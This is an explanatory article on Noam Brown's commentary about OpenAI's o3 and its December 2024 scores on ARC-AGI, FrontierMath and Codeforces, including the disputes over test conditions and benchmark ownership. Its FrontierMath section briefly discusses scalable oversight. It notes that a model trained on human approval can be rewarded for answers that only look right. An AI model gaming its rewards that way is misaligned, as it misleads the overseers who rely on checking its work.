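# Noam Brown's public commentary on OpenAI's o3 and its December 2024 benchmark results

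## What Brown wrote about o3, and the background to it

o3 is an artificial intelligence model that the American company OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024. It belongs to the o-series, a family of language models that write out a long stretch of working before they give an answer, and OpenAI introduced it with record scores on three hard tests: ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and Codeforces. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create the o-series, commented on the results in a handful of short posts on the social network X. He predicted that the progress would continue. He also thought people were making too much of one of the scores, and a month later he was complaining about hype.

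Brown was judging his employer's model and, to a degree, his own work. He could see results that nobody outside OpenAI could, which is a reason to take his posts seriously. But he also had an obvious interest in o3 looking good, so it makes sense to check what he wrote against evidence that OpenAI did not produce.

### From poker to language models

Brown spent the first part of his career on programs that play games. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) recalled that an annual contest between research labs' poker bots turned into a race to scale up models. In 2015 his group at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four top professionals to 80,000 hands of poker, with $120,000 in prize money to motivate them. The group's bot, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand).

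Its successors both beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, Libratus in the two-player game in 2017 and Pluribus at six-player tables in 2019. Much of the improvement came from letting the program compute during a hand, whereas earlier bots had mostly played immediately from a strategy worked out in advance. Brown found that extra computing time during play helped as much as a very large increase in the size of the model.

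At Facebook's AI research group, FAIR, he also worked on a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy. He then applied the idea about thinking time to language models at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025). Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the page for a 2025 interview, gives him shared credit for o1, the first model in the series.

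### Test-time compute and reasoning models

A language model uses computing power during training and again each time it works on an answer. The computing used for answers is called test-time compute, or inference compute. Until 2024, most of the growth in computing had gone into training. Brown's slides put the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a cent, at a time when training costs had grown rapidly. That gap largely explains his optimism, because if longer thinking helps, such a low cost per answer leaves developers a lot of room to let the model work for longer.

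Whether more thinking time helps depends on the problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview about o1, Brown contrasted naming the capital of Bhutan with solving a Sudoku. Someone who doesn't know the capital can think for two years and be no closer to it, but someone solving a Sudoku can go through the possibilities and easily recognise the right one. Brown called this a generator-verifier gap, meaning that finding a correct solution is much harder than recognising one. He presented this as his own view of what reasoning is and said that others in the field define it differently.

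His example from games was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It spent about 30 seconds on each move, and Brown said that without that time it was noticeably worse than the best humans. It used the time to explore possible moves with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, but this did not work for poker, and each game needed its own method. Brown was struck that o1 had a single way of thinking for longer that worked across many kinds of problem.

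A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. During training, the model works through problems in text, and a computer checks its answers. When an answer is right, the training procedure makes similar reasoning more likely. Over many problems, the model develops habits that nobody programmed. Hunter Lightman, who had spent years trying to get language models to do mathematics, told Sequoia Capital that he became convinced when he saw a chain of thought in which the model stopped, wrote that its approach was wrong and tried another. He had not expected that from a system that just predicts the next word-piece. Brown said he became convinced around the same time.

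The method suits mathematics and programming, where a right answer is easy to tell from a wrong one, but it is less obviously suited to other tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* cited the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that o1 did no better than OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o on writing style or summaries, and sometimes did worse.

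There is also more than one way to use test-time compute. The simplest is a longer chain of thought. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Noam Brown*, Brown compared this to having five hours for a school exam instead of five minutes. When the wait becomes intolerable, developers can run many attempts, or many copies of the model, side by side, which Brown described as less efficient but faster. OpenAI had tried something similar with o1. Its *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reported that a version of the model passed the gold-medal threshold on problems from a programming olympiad when it could make 10,000 submissions per problem.

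### The announcement of 20 December

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 ninety-nine days later. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, explained that the company had got from one to the other by further scaling up the reinforcement learning. Three results drew most of the attention:

- ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples, and o3 scored 75.7% or 87.5% depending on how much computing it used.
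- FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, running from upper-undergraduate level to questions that winners of the Fields Medal find challenging, and o3 solved about 25% of them where earlier models had managed 2%.
- Codeforces is a website for programming contests that gives competitors a chess-style rating, and OpenAI estimated o3's at just over 2,700, among the best few hundred human contestants.

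OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, the date of its *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, but this was a different version from the December model. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzle benchmark, notes the difference, which OpenAI confirmed. Brown's posts that winter are therefore about "December o3", which almost nobody outside OpenAI could try.

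### The forecast

In *o3, Oh My*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2024) reproduced four of Brown's posts before the end of December. He gave no dates, but in one post Brown wrote that OpenAI had announced o1 just three months earlier and o3 that day, which dates the post to 20 December. Brown added, "We have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue."

This is a forecast, and a confident one, but it is looser than it looks. Brown named no benchmark, no rate and no end date. On the weakest reading he meant that more reinforcement learning and more thinking time would go on producing better models, which is how The Decoder took it. On a stronger reading the three months are part of the claim, and another jump of similar size was due around the end of March 2025. Jason Wei, a colleague at OpenAI, spelled out what Brown had left implicit. Wei wrote that the step from o1 to o3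 showed how fast progress would be with the new method, much faster than the one or two years between models under the old one. (Critics soon objected to the way the two of them counted the three months.)

Simon Willison, a programmer who kept a running record of the broadcast, noted down two of OpenAI's charts, which give some idea of the trajectory. On AIME, a competition for American high-school students, the o1 preview scored 56.7%, the full o1 83.3% and o3 96.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the figures were 78.3%, 78.0% and 87.7%. The mathematics scores rose at each step, though o3's was already close to the maximum. On the science questions, all the gain came between the full o1 and o3. Three points on a chart are little support for "every reason to believe". Presumably Brown was also relying on earlier results from giving game-playing programs more time to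 think, and on whatever OpenAI was seeing in unannounced models, but readers of the post had no way to assess that evidence.

One of them answered with a jibe, "Waiting for singularity bros to discover economics." The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control or understanding, and the implied objection was presumably that costs and scarcity get in the way of such progress. Brown replied, "I worked at the federal reserve for 2 years." It is a good retort, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it gives a credential and no argument about what might slow the trajectory down or what continuing it would cost.

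### FrontierMath and the question of oversight

Brown's post about FrontierMath is more ambitious than the forecast and more carefully hedged. He called the score the result he was "most excited about". He wrote that even if language models are dumb in some ways, saturating tests like FrontierMath "would suggest AI is surpassing top human intelligence in certain domains". (To saturate a test is to score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes strong models.) When that happened, he wrote, scientific research might accelerate broadly.

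Brown's post interprets a result that did not yet exist. The December version of o3 had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath's problems, far from saturation, so read literally, the post does not claim that o3 had overtaken anyone. Readers could easily miss this on a day of record scores. The word "suggest" hedges his claim further. The post does commit him to the view that a model able to solve nearly all of FrontierMath would be showing something about intelligence in that domain, not just skill at the test.

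He concluded that safety topics such as scalable oversight "may soon stop being hypothetical" and that the field needed to make research on them a priority. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check themselves. Ordinary supervision relies on the supervisor recognising bad answers. Once a model works beyond the level of the available experts, it may produce a proof or a research plan with a flaw that none of them can find, so their approval is weak evidence that the work is sound. Training suffers too, because a model rewarded for human approval can earn rewards for answers that only look right. Researchers have tried splitting a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to check, and having a second model look for faults in an answer.

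FrontierMath mostly avoids this difficulty because a computer can check the final answers. The difficulty arises when people use such a model on questions without an answer key. Ethan Mollick, a management professor whom thezvi also quoted, said that o3's answer to a very hard question is likely to be correct, but that being sure of it takes tremendous expertise. Unlike the Sudoku puzzles in Brown's example, these questions are not much easier to check than to solve. The call for oversight research is therefore the part of the post that depends least on the benchmark, since a model could be well short of the best mathematicians and still produce work that most of its users cannot check.

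### The caution about ARC-AGI

Brown was much less enthusiastic about ARC-AGI. He thought people were "overindexing" on the o3 result, or giving it too much weight. He argued that people have repeatedly claimed that a benchmark requires superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's), then been underwhelmed by the model that beat it. He made an exception for François Chollet and Mike Knoop, the founders of ARC Prize. He said they had always been clear that beating ARC-AGI would not imply superintelligence, or even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, though others had assumed it would.

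Brown disputed what people inferred from the score, not the score itself. His caution deserves some credit, since he worked for OpenAI, whose result was causing the excitement. ARC Prize, which had no stake in o3, was calling it a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", and Brown could have let that stand.

His argument is hard to limit to one benchmark, though. If tests often look like proof of superhuman intelligence until a machine beats them, the same could be true of FrontierMath, and saturating it would then not support the inference Brown hoped to draw. Probably the best reply on Brown's behalf is that the tests are different in kind. Ordinary people can do most of the grid puzzles, whereas Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI said that FrontierMath problems can take experts hours or days. A machine that solves those problems is at least doing something very few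 humans can do. Solving them doesn't show that it can do anything else a mathematician does, and Brown's remark about models being "dumb in some ways" suggests he knew this.

Brown did not mention Codeforces in any of his four December posts. Others were enthusiastic about that score, including McAleese, who wrote that he had expected the milestone to come later than December 2024.

### "Vague AI hype"

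By mid-January 2025 a rumour was going round X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. In the Fortune article *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, Nolan (2025) traced it partly to teasers from OpenAI employees. One OpenAI researcher, Stephen McAleer, wrote that he rather missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". Another source was a post by the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that reasoning models could produce the data to train their successors, and speculated that OpenAI might have reached the point where its models could take over AI research.

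On Friday 17 January Brown posted: "Lots of vague AI hype on social media these days." He said there were good reasons to be optimistic about further progress, but "plenty of unsolved research problems ...". He still believed that o1 represented a new scaling paradigm, or way of turning computing power into ability. He wrote that OpenAI was early in scaling it and had not yet achieved superintelligence.

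The Decoder read this as a direct challenge to statements such as McAleer's. It is also slightly at odds with Brown's post of four weeks earlier. "Every reason to believe" had become "good reasons to be optimistic", and unsolved research problems can stop a trajectory from continuing. The two posts are reasonably consistent if the December forecast was only about scaling, since the method could keep improving with scale and still leave some problems unsolved. They are harder to reconcile if Brown meant another o3-sized jump every three months. Brown was in line with his employer in playing down the rumours. On the following Monday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had not built AGI and would not be deploying it the next month, and told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

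## ARC-AGI: a test run with an outside organisation

Of the three results that drew attention in December 2024, only the ARC-AGI scores came from a test that someone outside OpenAI helped to run. ARC Prize tested o3 on its own puzzles, and its president, Greg Kamradt, said publicly that it had verified the results. That makes them better evidence than scores OpenAI produced alone, but ARC Prize was not fully independent of OpenAI. It presented the results on OpenAI's broadcast and planned to work with the company on new benchmarks the following year.

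### The puzzles

Each ARC-AGI task is a puzzle with a few pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In an easy task, the first grid might contain several shapes and the second only the largest of them. The solver then has two guesses to produce the right output for a new set of shapes.

François Chollet, a computer scientist, created the puzzles in 2019 to measure intelligence in both people and machines. He worried that skill gained through practice can be mistaken for intelligence. He argued that with enough training data, a language model can become skilled at almost any task by storing many small procedures and retrieving the right one, but that this doesn't help with a task unlike anything it has stored.

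The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell set out the assumptions behind the test in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, on the blog aiguide. A solver should need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, symmetry and space. It should need little or no practice on ARC puzzles, and no more than one to four demonstrations of each new task. Chollet also suggested that an intelligent system should need little computing. The version of o3 tested in December 2024 had practised on ARC puzzles and used a great deal of computing, and most of the arguments about its score concern one or the other.

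Chollet made 1,000 tasks by hand. Of these, 400 are for training, 400 make up a harder public evaluation set and 100 are fully private. The last 100 are "semi-private". ARC Prize doesn't publish them, but developers could in principle see them when ARC Prize tests commercial models, which run on the developers' computers.

### The December scores

ARC Prize tested December o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public ones. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran each set twice, once with 6 samples per task and once with 1,024. A sample is one complete attempt. As Mitchell understood it, the most common answer among the samples counted as o3's answer.

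| Tasks | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 semi-private | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 82.8% | 91.5% |

GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. Chollet put o1 well above GPT-4o but gave no figure. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) puts the ceiling at about 30% for typical systems that write a single chain of thought, a group that presumably includes o1.

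Only the 75.7% score qualified for the public leaderboard, because ARC Prize capped computing costs at $10,000 per run. The run with 1,024 samples used about 172 times as much computing, far over the limit.

All of that extra computing went into more attempts. ARC Prize's counts for the semi-private tasks work out at roughly 56,000 tokens (word-pieces) per attempt in both runs, so o3 wasn't thinking for longer each time. The score rose by about 12 percentage points, or roughly 5 points for every tenfold increase in computing. Brown has called this kind of parallel test-time compute less efficient but faster. A task took about 14 minutes in the larger run and a little over one minute in the smaller.

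o3 scored higher on the public tasks, which could mean that it had an advantage on puzzles already available online. But a score of about 76% on 100 tasks has a standard error of around 4 points, so a 7-point gap is weak evidence. Mitchell also thought 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions. The jump from GPT-4o's 5%, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

### Practice on the training set

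OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained December o3 on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, wrote that this raised "serious questions" about the announcement. He argued, in thezvi's paraphrase, that a true AGI would not need to train on the training set. Another commenter thought this training explained the whole gain.

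Rythm Garg, replying for OpenAI, said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that OpenAI had not further tuned the final version for particular subjects. He added that the team hadn't been thinking about ARC-AGI when it trained the model. Mowshowitz largely sided with OpenAI, pointing out that the previous record-holders had trained on far more ARC-style data, much of it synthetic, and that o3's prompt was little more than an instruction to find the common rule.

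Garg's answer addresses the suspicion that OpenAI had built a special puzzle-solving model, but it doesn't fully address Marcus's objection. Training on the training set broke no rule, but Chollet meant the test to measure how a solver copes with something new, and training on 300 puzzles of the same kind makes the test less new, however small their share of the data. Testing a version of the model trained without them would show how much they helped, but ARC Prize said in December that it had not yet done this.

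The closest thing to that test came in April 2025, with the released o3. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI, although the model had probably seen some of the puzzles, since they are public. It scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize didn't count this result because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles.

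The released o3 could also take in images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less test-time compute available than December o3, so these scores don't show how much of the drop from 75.7% came from the lack of direct training on the puzzles. Still, the released model scored well above the 30% at which earlier systems had levelled off, so that training probably wasn't the whole explanation for the December score.

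### Reasoning or grid size

Chollet thought that o3 had an ability earlier language models lacked. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, guided by some kind of evaluator, until it had in effect written a new program for the puzzle in ordinary language. He acknowledged that this was speculation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the talk of search was misguided and suggested that o3 could simply be one language model writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had not explained the method, and Mitchell didn't know which of them was right.

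Mitchell was more interested in whether o3 had solved the puzzles with the kind of abstraction Chollet wanted to measure. An abstract idea should carry over to new cases. She gave the example of a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game Breakout very well, then did much worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which moves to make for which patterns of pixels, without any concept of a paddle. Mitchell called o3's performance "quite amazing" but thought the scores could not rule out that it had done something similar. She wanted to see o3 tested on variations of the same puzzles, and on the same concepts outside coloured grids.

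She had also complained about "brute-force compute" but then withdrew the phrase, because a trained model produces each attempt rather than guessing blindly. Her complaint about the amount of computing still stands, at least for the run with 1,024 samples.

Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher, suspected that much of the jump came from o3's ability to handle larger grids. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, on the blog anokas, he sorted the public tasks by the number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and struggled above about 512 cells, while the December version of o3 coped with perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, so a model that learns to handle grids of that size can suddenly solve a large share of the benchmark. In a study that gave each task to about ten online workers, grid size made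 no difference to how hard people found the task.

The tasks are hard for a language model partly because it receives the grid as a line of digits. Two cells that touch in a column may be dozens of digits apart, and the model has to write out the answer without skipping a row. In several of its failures, o3 clearly had the right idea but produced a grid of the wrong size or left out a row.

Bober-Irizar also tested o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on enlarged puzzles. He took 39 puzzles that it had solved on the first try and duplicated every row and column. The rules stayed the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. The experiment was small, and he could not repeat it on o3 because he had no access to that model. Still, it is good evidence that grid size alone could make a model fail a puzzle whose rule it had already found.

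He concluded that ARC-AGI may have understated how well earlier models reasoned and overstated o3's gain. He acknowledged the objection that a generally intelligent system should cope with a larger grid. Even so, the threshold matters when interpreting trends in the scores, because a gradual improvement in handling long inputs could look like a leap on this test.

### Where Chollet and Brown agreed

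Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI. In the same report, he wrote that passing ARC-AGI is not the same as achieving AGI, and that he didn't think o3 was AGI because it still failed on some very easy tasks. Brown agreed that the score did not prove o3 was AGI, and his complaint about "overindexing" was aimed at people who had accepted Chollet's praise but ignored his caveats.

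Chollet was much more enthusiastic about the score than Brown, and a year later ARC Prize (2025) called AI reasoning systems a technology "on par with the invention of LLMs" (large language models). But Brown's caution fits some details in Chollet's report that got less attention, which showed that a high score no longer required a frontier language model. Simple programs that tried out rules had reached up to 50% years earlier, and a combination of many contest entries that used little computing power could now score 81% on the private tasks.

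Brown and Chollet disagreed more about what would happen next. Brown saw every reason for the trajectory to continue. Chollet thought it was unclear how far o3's method would scale, and he was already preparing a test on which he expected o3 to do badly.

### The harder versions

Based on early trials, Chollet thought o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He took this to mean that people could still write puzzles that are easy for humans and hard for AI. He wrote that AGI would be here once that became impossible.

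ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, kept the pairs of grids but aimed for more complex tasks that would separate strong systems more finely. The Decoder reported about 4% for o3 at low compute, and 100% for a panel of people. A month later the released o3 got 1.9% at its low setting and 2.9% at medium. So Chollet was right, and 30% turned out to be generous. (None of these runs used anything like 1,024 samples per task, so they don't quite test the "even at high compute" part of his prediction.)

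ARC Prize's web page *ARC-AGI-2* claimed that log-linear scaling would not be enough to beat the new version of the benchmark. Scaling is log-linear when each fixed gain in score requires multiplying the computing power by a fixed factor, as in the two December runs. If the claim was right, Brown's trajectory would need new ideas as well as more computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 stayed hard for most of two years, and the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen's at 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The benchmark is therefore no longer hard for AI, but these systems were built for the contest and were not successors to o3, so they are poor evidence about OpenAI's own progress. Faisal credited the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and to methods that adapt while they work on a puzzle, which is consistent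 with ARC Prize's claim that new techniques would be necessary.

Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026 and replaces the static puzzles with small games. The games come without instructions or a stated goal, so the player has to find out by experiment how each one works. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more moves than a human baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51% at the launch and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by 3 September the model had reached 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% on a setup that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. As of December, the best scores are 81.2% on the standard setup, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 100% on the other, by GPT-6.2 Astra.

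The gap between the setups raised a new form of Bober-Irizar's question. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the near-perfect result to the harness, the software around the model. OpenAI had made a related argument in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), blaming the official setup for the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness clearly matters a great deal, but OpenAI's adapter can't explain why the best score on ARC Prize's own setup also rose eightfold between July and September.

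Chollet's prediction has therefore partly held up. ARC Prize has twice produced a new test that the best models of the day failed almost completely, but each stayed difficult for less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 less than two, while ARC-AGI-3 lost most of its difficulty within six months. People are still reluctant to call the top-scoring models AGI, much as Brown would have expected. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called success on ARC-AGI "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI.

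ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people may not find these tasks easy, and if they don't, a low AI score would no longer be the kind of evidence Chollet had in mind in 2024.

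## FrontierMath and Codeforces: scores reported by OpenAI

o3's scores on FrontierMath and Codeforces, which no outsider had checked, both depend on how many attempts the model made at each problem, and in December 2024 OpenAI gave that number for neither. It explained most of the Codeforces method two months later. As for FrontierMath, the benchmark's own lead mathematician was still guessing in March 2025.

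### Three tiers of problems

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath on 8 November 2024, six weeks before the o3 announcement. About a quarter of the problems are Tier 1, roughly as hard as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or a top undergraduate contest. Half are Tier 2, which requires serious graduate-level knowledge. The remaining quarter are Tier 3, which consists of research problems for people with experience in the relevant field. The answers are often large numbers, so a blind guess will almost certainly fail.

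Earlier models solved about 2% of the problems, and o1-preview solved about 6% when it had eight tries at each. In a post that thezvi reproduced, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said o3 had reached 25% about a year before his median forecast of the end of 2025. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, was also shocked. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office, Glazer expected a model with that score to "crush the IMO".

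Since a quarter of the benchmark is at olympiad level, a model could in principle score 25% without solving any research problems, but o3 solved problems in every tier. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quoted Glazer's breakdown of the problems models had solved up to then: about 40% were Tier 1, 50% Tier 2 and 10% Tier 3. If o3's solutions were split the same way, it solved about 40% of Tier 1, 25% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3.

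Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". He didn't elaborate, but presumably he meant that a model can sometimes spot a pattern and compute the right number, which earns full credit on FrontierMath, without being able to prove that the pattern holds.

### The two-shaded bar

In OpenAI's FrontierMath chart, the bar for o3 was dark up to about 7% and lighter from there to 25.2%. OpenAI didn't explain the shading, and people interpreted it differently.

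Besiroglu described the 25.2% as pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with one attempt at each. But *OpenAI's o3* (2024) pointed out that in OpenAI's charts for o1, the solid part of a bar was the single-attempt score and the shaded part was the score from a majority vote among 64 samples. If the o3 chart used the same shading, o3 solved only about 7% of the problems with one attempt. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* interpreted the two shades as the settings used on ARC-AGI, 6 attempts and about 1,000. Mark Chen of OpenAI said on the broadcast that o3 got the 25.2% in "aggressive test-time settings", which is compatible with any of these interpretations.

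Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an attempt. Suppose o3 works through a problem 64 times and submits the most common answer, without being told which of the 64 were right. It has made 64 attempts but submitted only one answer. Giving it credit if any of the 64 answers were correct would inflate the score. OpenAI apparently counted one submission per problem, so the 25.2% is probably a fair score for o3 with a very large amount of computing.

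Comparing o3's 25% with the earlier 2% is not fair, though. If the dark part of the bar shows o3 under the same conditions as its predecessors, the like-for-like improvement was from 2% to about 7%, and the rest came from test-time compute. Brown would hardly mind, since he argued that more thinking time produces better answers. But a reader who saw "2% to 25%" would have overestimated how much the model itself had improved.

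### Who owned the problems

On the day of the announcement, Nat McAleese of OpenAI called FrontierMath one of two "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated" test sets, meaning that o3 could not have seen the problems in training. He did not mention that OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, as Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, and had access to both the questions and the solutions. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the benchmark's November launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. On 20 December, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention ownership or access.

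Many of the 60 or more mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and keep the problems out of email so that no AI company could get them. In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained on the forum LessWrong. The press picked up the dispute within days, and Meyer (2025) took the headline *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* from Gary Marcus's description of how OpenAI had presented o3.

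Besiroglu apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch had a holdout set OpenAI had not seen. The claim about the holdout set was at best premature, since Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer also wrote that Epoch had not yet independently verified the 25% score. Epoch's clarification describes 50 problems that it was "finalizing", for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

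The verbal agreement also covered only training. A company that has the answers can test each new version of a model on the benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score, without training on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this with o3. Glazer personally believed that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results.

Some later evidence supports him. Epoch then built Tier 4, a set of even harder problems. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of them, while Epoch held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If access to the solutions were a big help, the model should have solved a larger share of the 28. The sets are small, one may be easier than the other, and GPT-5.2 Pro is a different model from o3. Still, it would be odd for OpenAI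 to have gained much from its access in 2024 and nothing visible later.

### Epoch's own test

Epoch published its first results for the released o3 on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reported that the model scored about 10%. A gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be due to chance on sets of this size, since the standard errors are only about 2 or 3 points.

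The gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's has several other possible explanations. The released o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI tested in December. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more test-time compute or a better scaffold. Epoch also used a version of the benchmark with 290 problems, while OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier version with 180. BusinessGhana pointed out that OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score in line with Epoch's, presumably the dark part of the bar.

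Results for o3-mini, a smaller model, suggest that the testing conditions can account for most of a gap this large. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it could run Python code. Epoch got 11% with its own scaffold. Glazer read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run and found it extremely long. It went back and forth between arguments, corrected many errors and backtracked until it reached a high-confidence solution. The extra computing was therefore useful, but Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the same performance.

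### Brown's condition

Brown's conclusion about top human intelligence depended on models saturating tests like FrontierMath. Later models have come much closer to that than o3 did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a 12 June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. When the answer key is wrong, a model can lose credit for a correct answer, so o3's scores may have been somewhat too low, and the old version may have been impossible to saturate.

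Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the corrected version of FrontierMath and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10% on that tier in early 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability in September, so the best FrontierMath scores are probably higher now.

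Tier 4 scores still separated two leading models by 13 points, so strictly speaking Fable 5 had not saturated the benchmark, but there was little room left. In September Epoch launched a new benchmark of 68 unsolved problems, as one would if problems with known answers were running out. Brown's condition seems to have been met, or very nearly, by the second half of 2026.

It is harder to say whether the conclusion follows. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts the most informative human baseline at 30–50%, well below the recent models. That estimate comes from a competition between teams on a small and unrepresentative part of the benchmark, with too few specialists in the relevant subjects. Top human intelligence is a higher standard. Specialists wrote the problems, and a specialist with several days to spend on a problem in their own field would presumably do much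 better than the teams did. The models clearly have a breadth that no single mathematician can match.

The form of the answers is another difficulty. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by a former IMO silver medallist, argues that problems with numerical answers tend to reward different skills from problems that require a proof. As far as the writer knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent IMO problem, despite scoring 32% on FrontierMath. On Hungarian school competition problems, it did worse than the writer had in ninth grade. The writer was using the ordinary chat version, so Glazer's reply about longer reasoning weakens the comparison, but Glazer had also expected the skills to carry over better than they did.

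In early 2025, a high FrontierMath score would have been fairly weak support for Brown's conclusion. Since then, AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, which is much better evidence than any score on this benchmark. Brown seems to have been right about mathematics.

He also thought that scientific research might accelerate broadly. Epoch found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. That is very fast adoption, but it is only one field, and some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose that they use AI.

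### How a model gets a Codeforces rating

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested o3 on simulated Codeforces contests rather than live ones. OpenAI used 12 contests for strong competitors, all held in late 2023 and 2024, after the cut-off for o3's training data. The model could submit up to ten programs for each problem, and it solved the problem if one of them passed all the tests.

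Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions. To avoid rewarding o3 for working on every problem at once, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed submissions. This gave o3 a place in each contest's standings. OpenAI then looked for the rating that best explained those places, given the ratings of the human contestants. As in chess, the probability that a competitor with rating A finishes ahead of one with rating B is

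1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A rating of 2727 would have put o3 about 175th in the world, according to a post that thezvi quoted. The same post gave 2469 as the rating of the median gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. By the rating formula, o3 would finish ahead of that medallist about 82% of the time. The best human competitors were still clearly stronger, solving more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered.

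### More than a thousand samples per problem

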